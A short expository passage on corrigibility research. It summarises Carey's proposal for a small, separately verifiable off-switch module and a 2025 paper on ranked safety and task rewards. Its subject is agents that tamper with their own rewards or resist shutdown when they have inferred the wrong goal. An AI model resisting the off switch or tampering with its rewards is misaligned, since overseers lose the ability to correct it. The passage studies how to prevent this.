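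Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small module that overrides everything else and that programmers can verify separately, and he recommends giving the assistant a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this design could work within an assistance game.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a different way. It proves that an agent maximising a single reward function can't always meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting correction when it could also tamper with its own rewards. It proposes ranking separate rewards instead, with safety above the task, so that no gain in the task could make up for resisting the off switch. With either design, an assistant that had inferred the wrong goal should still stop when told to.
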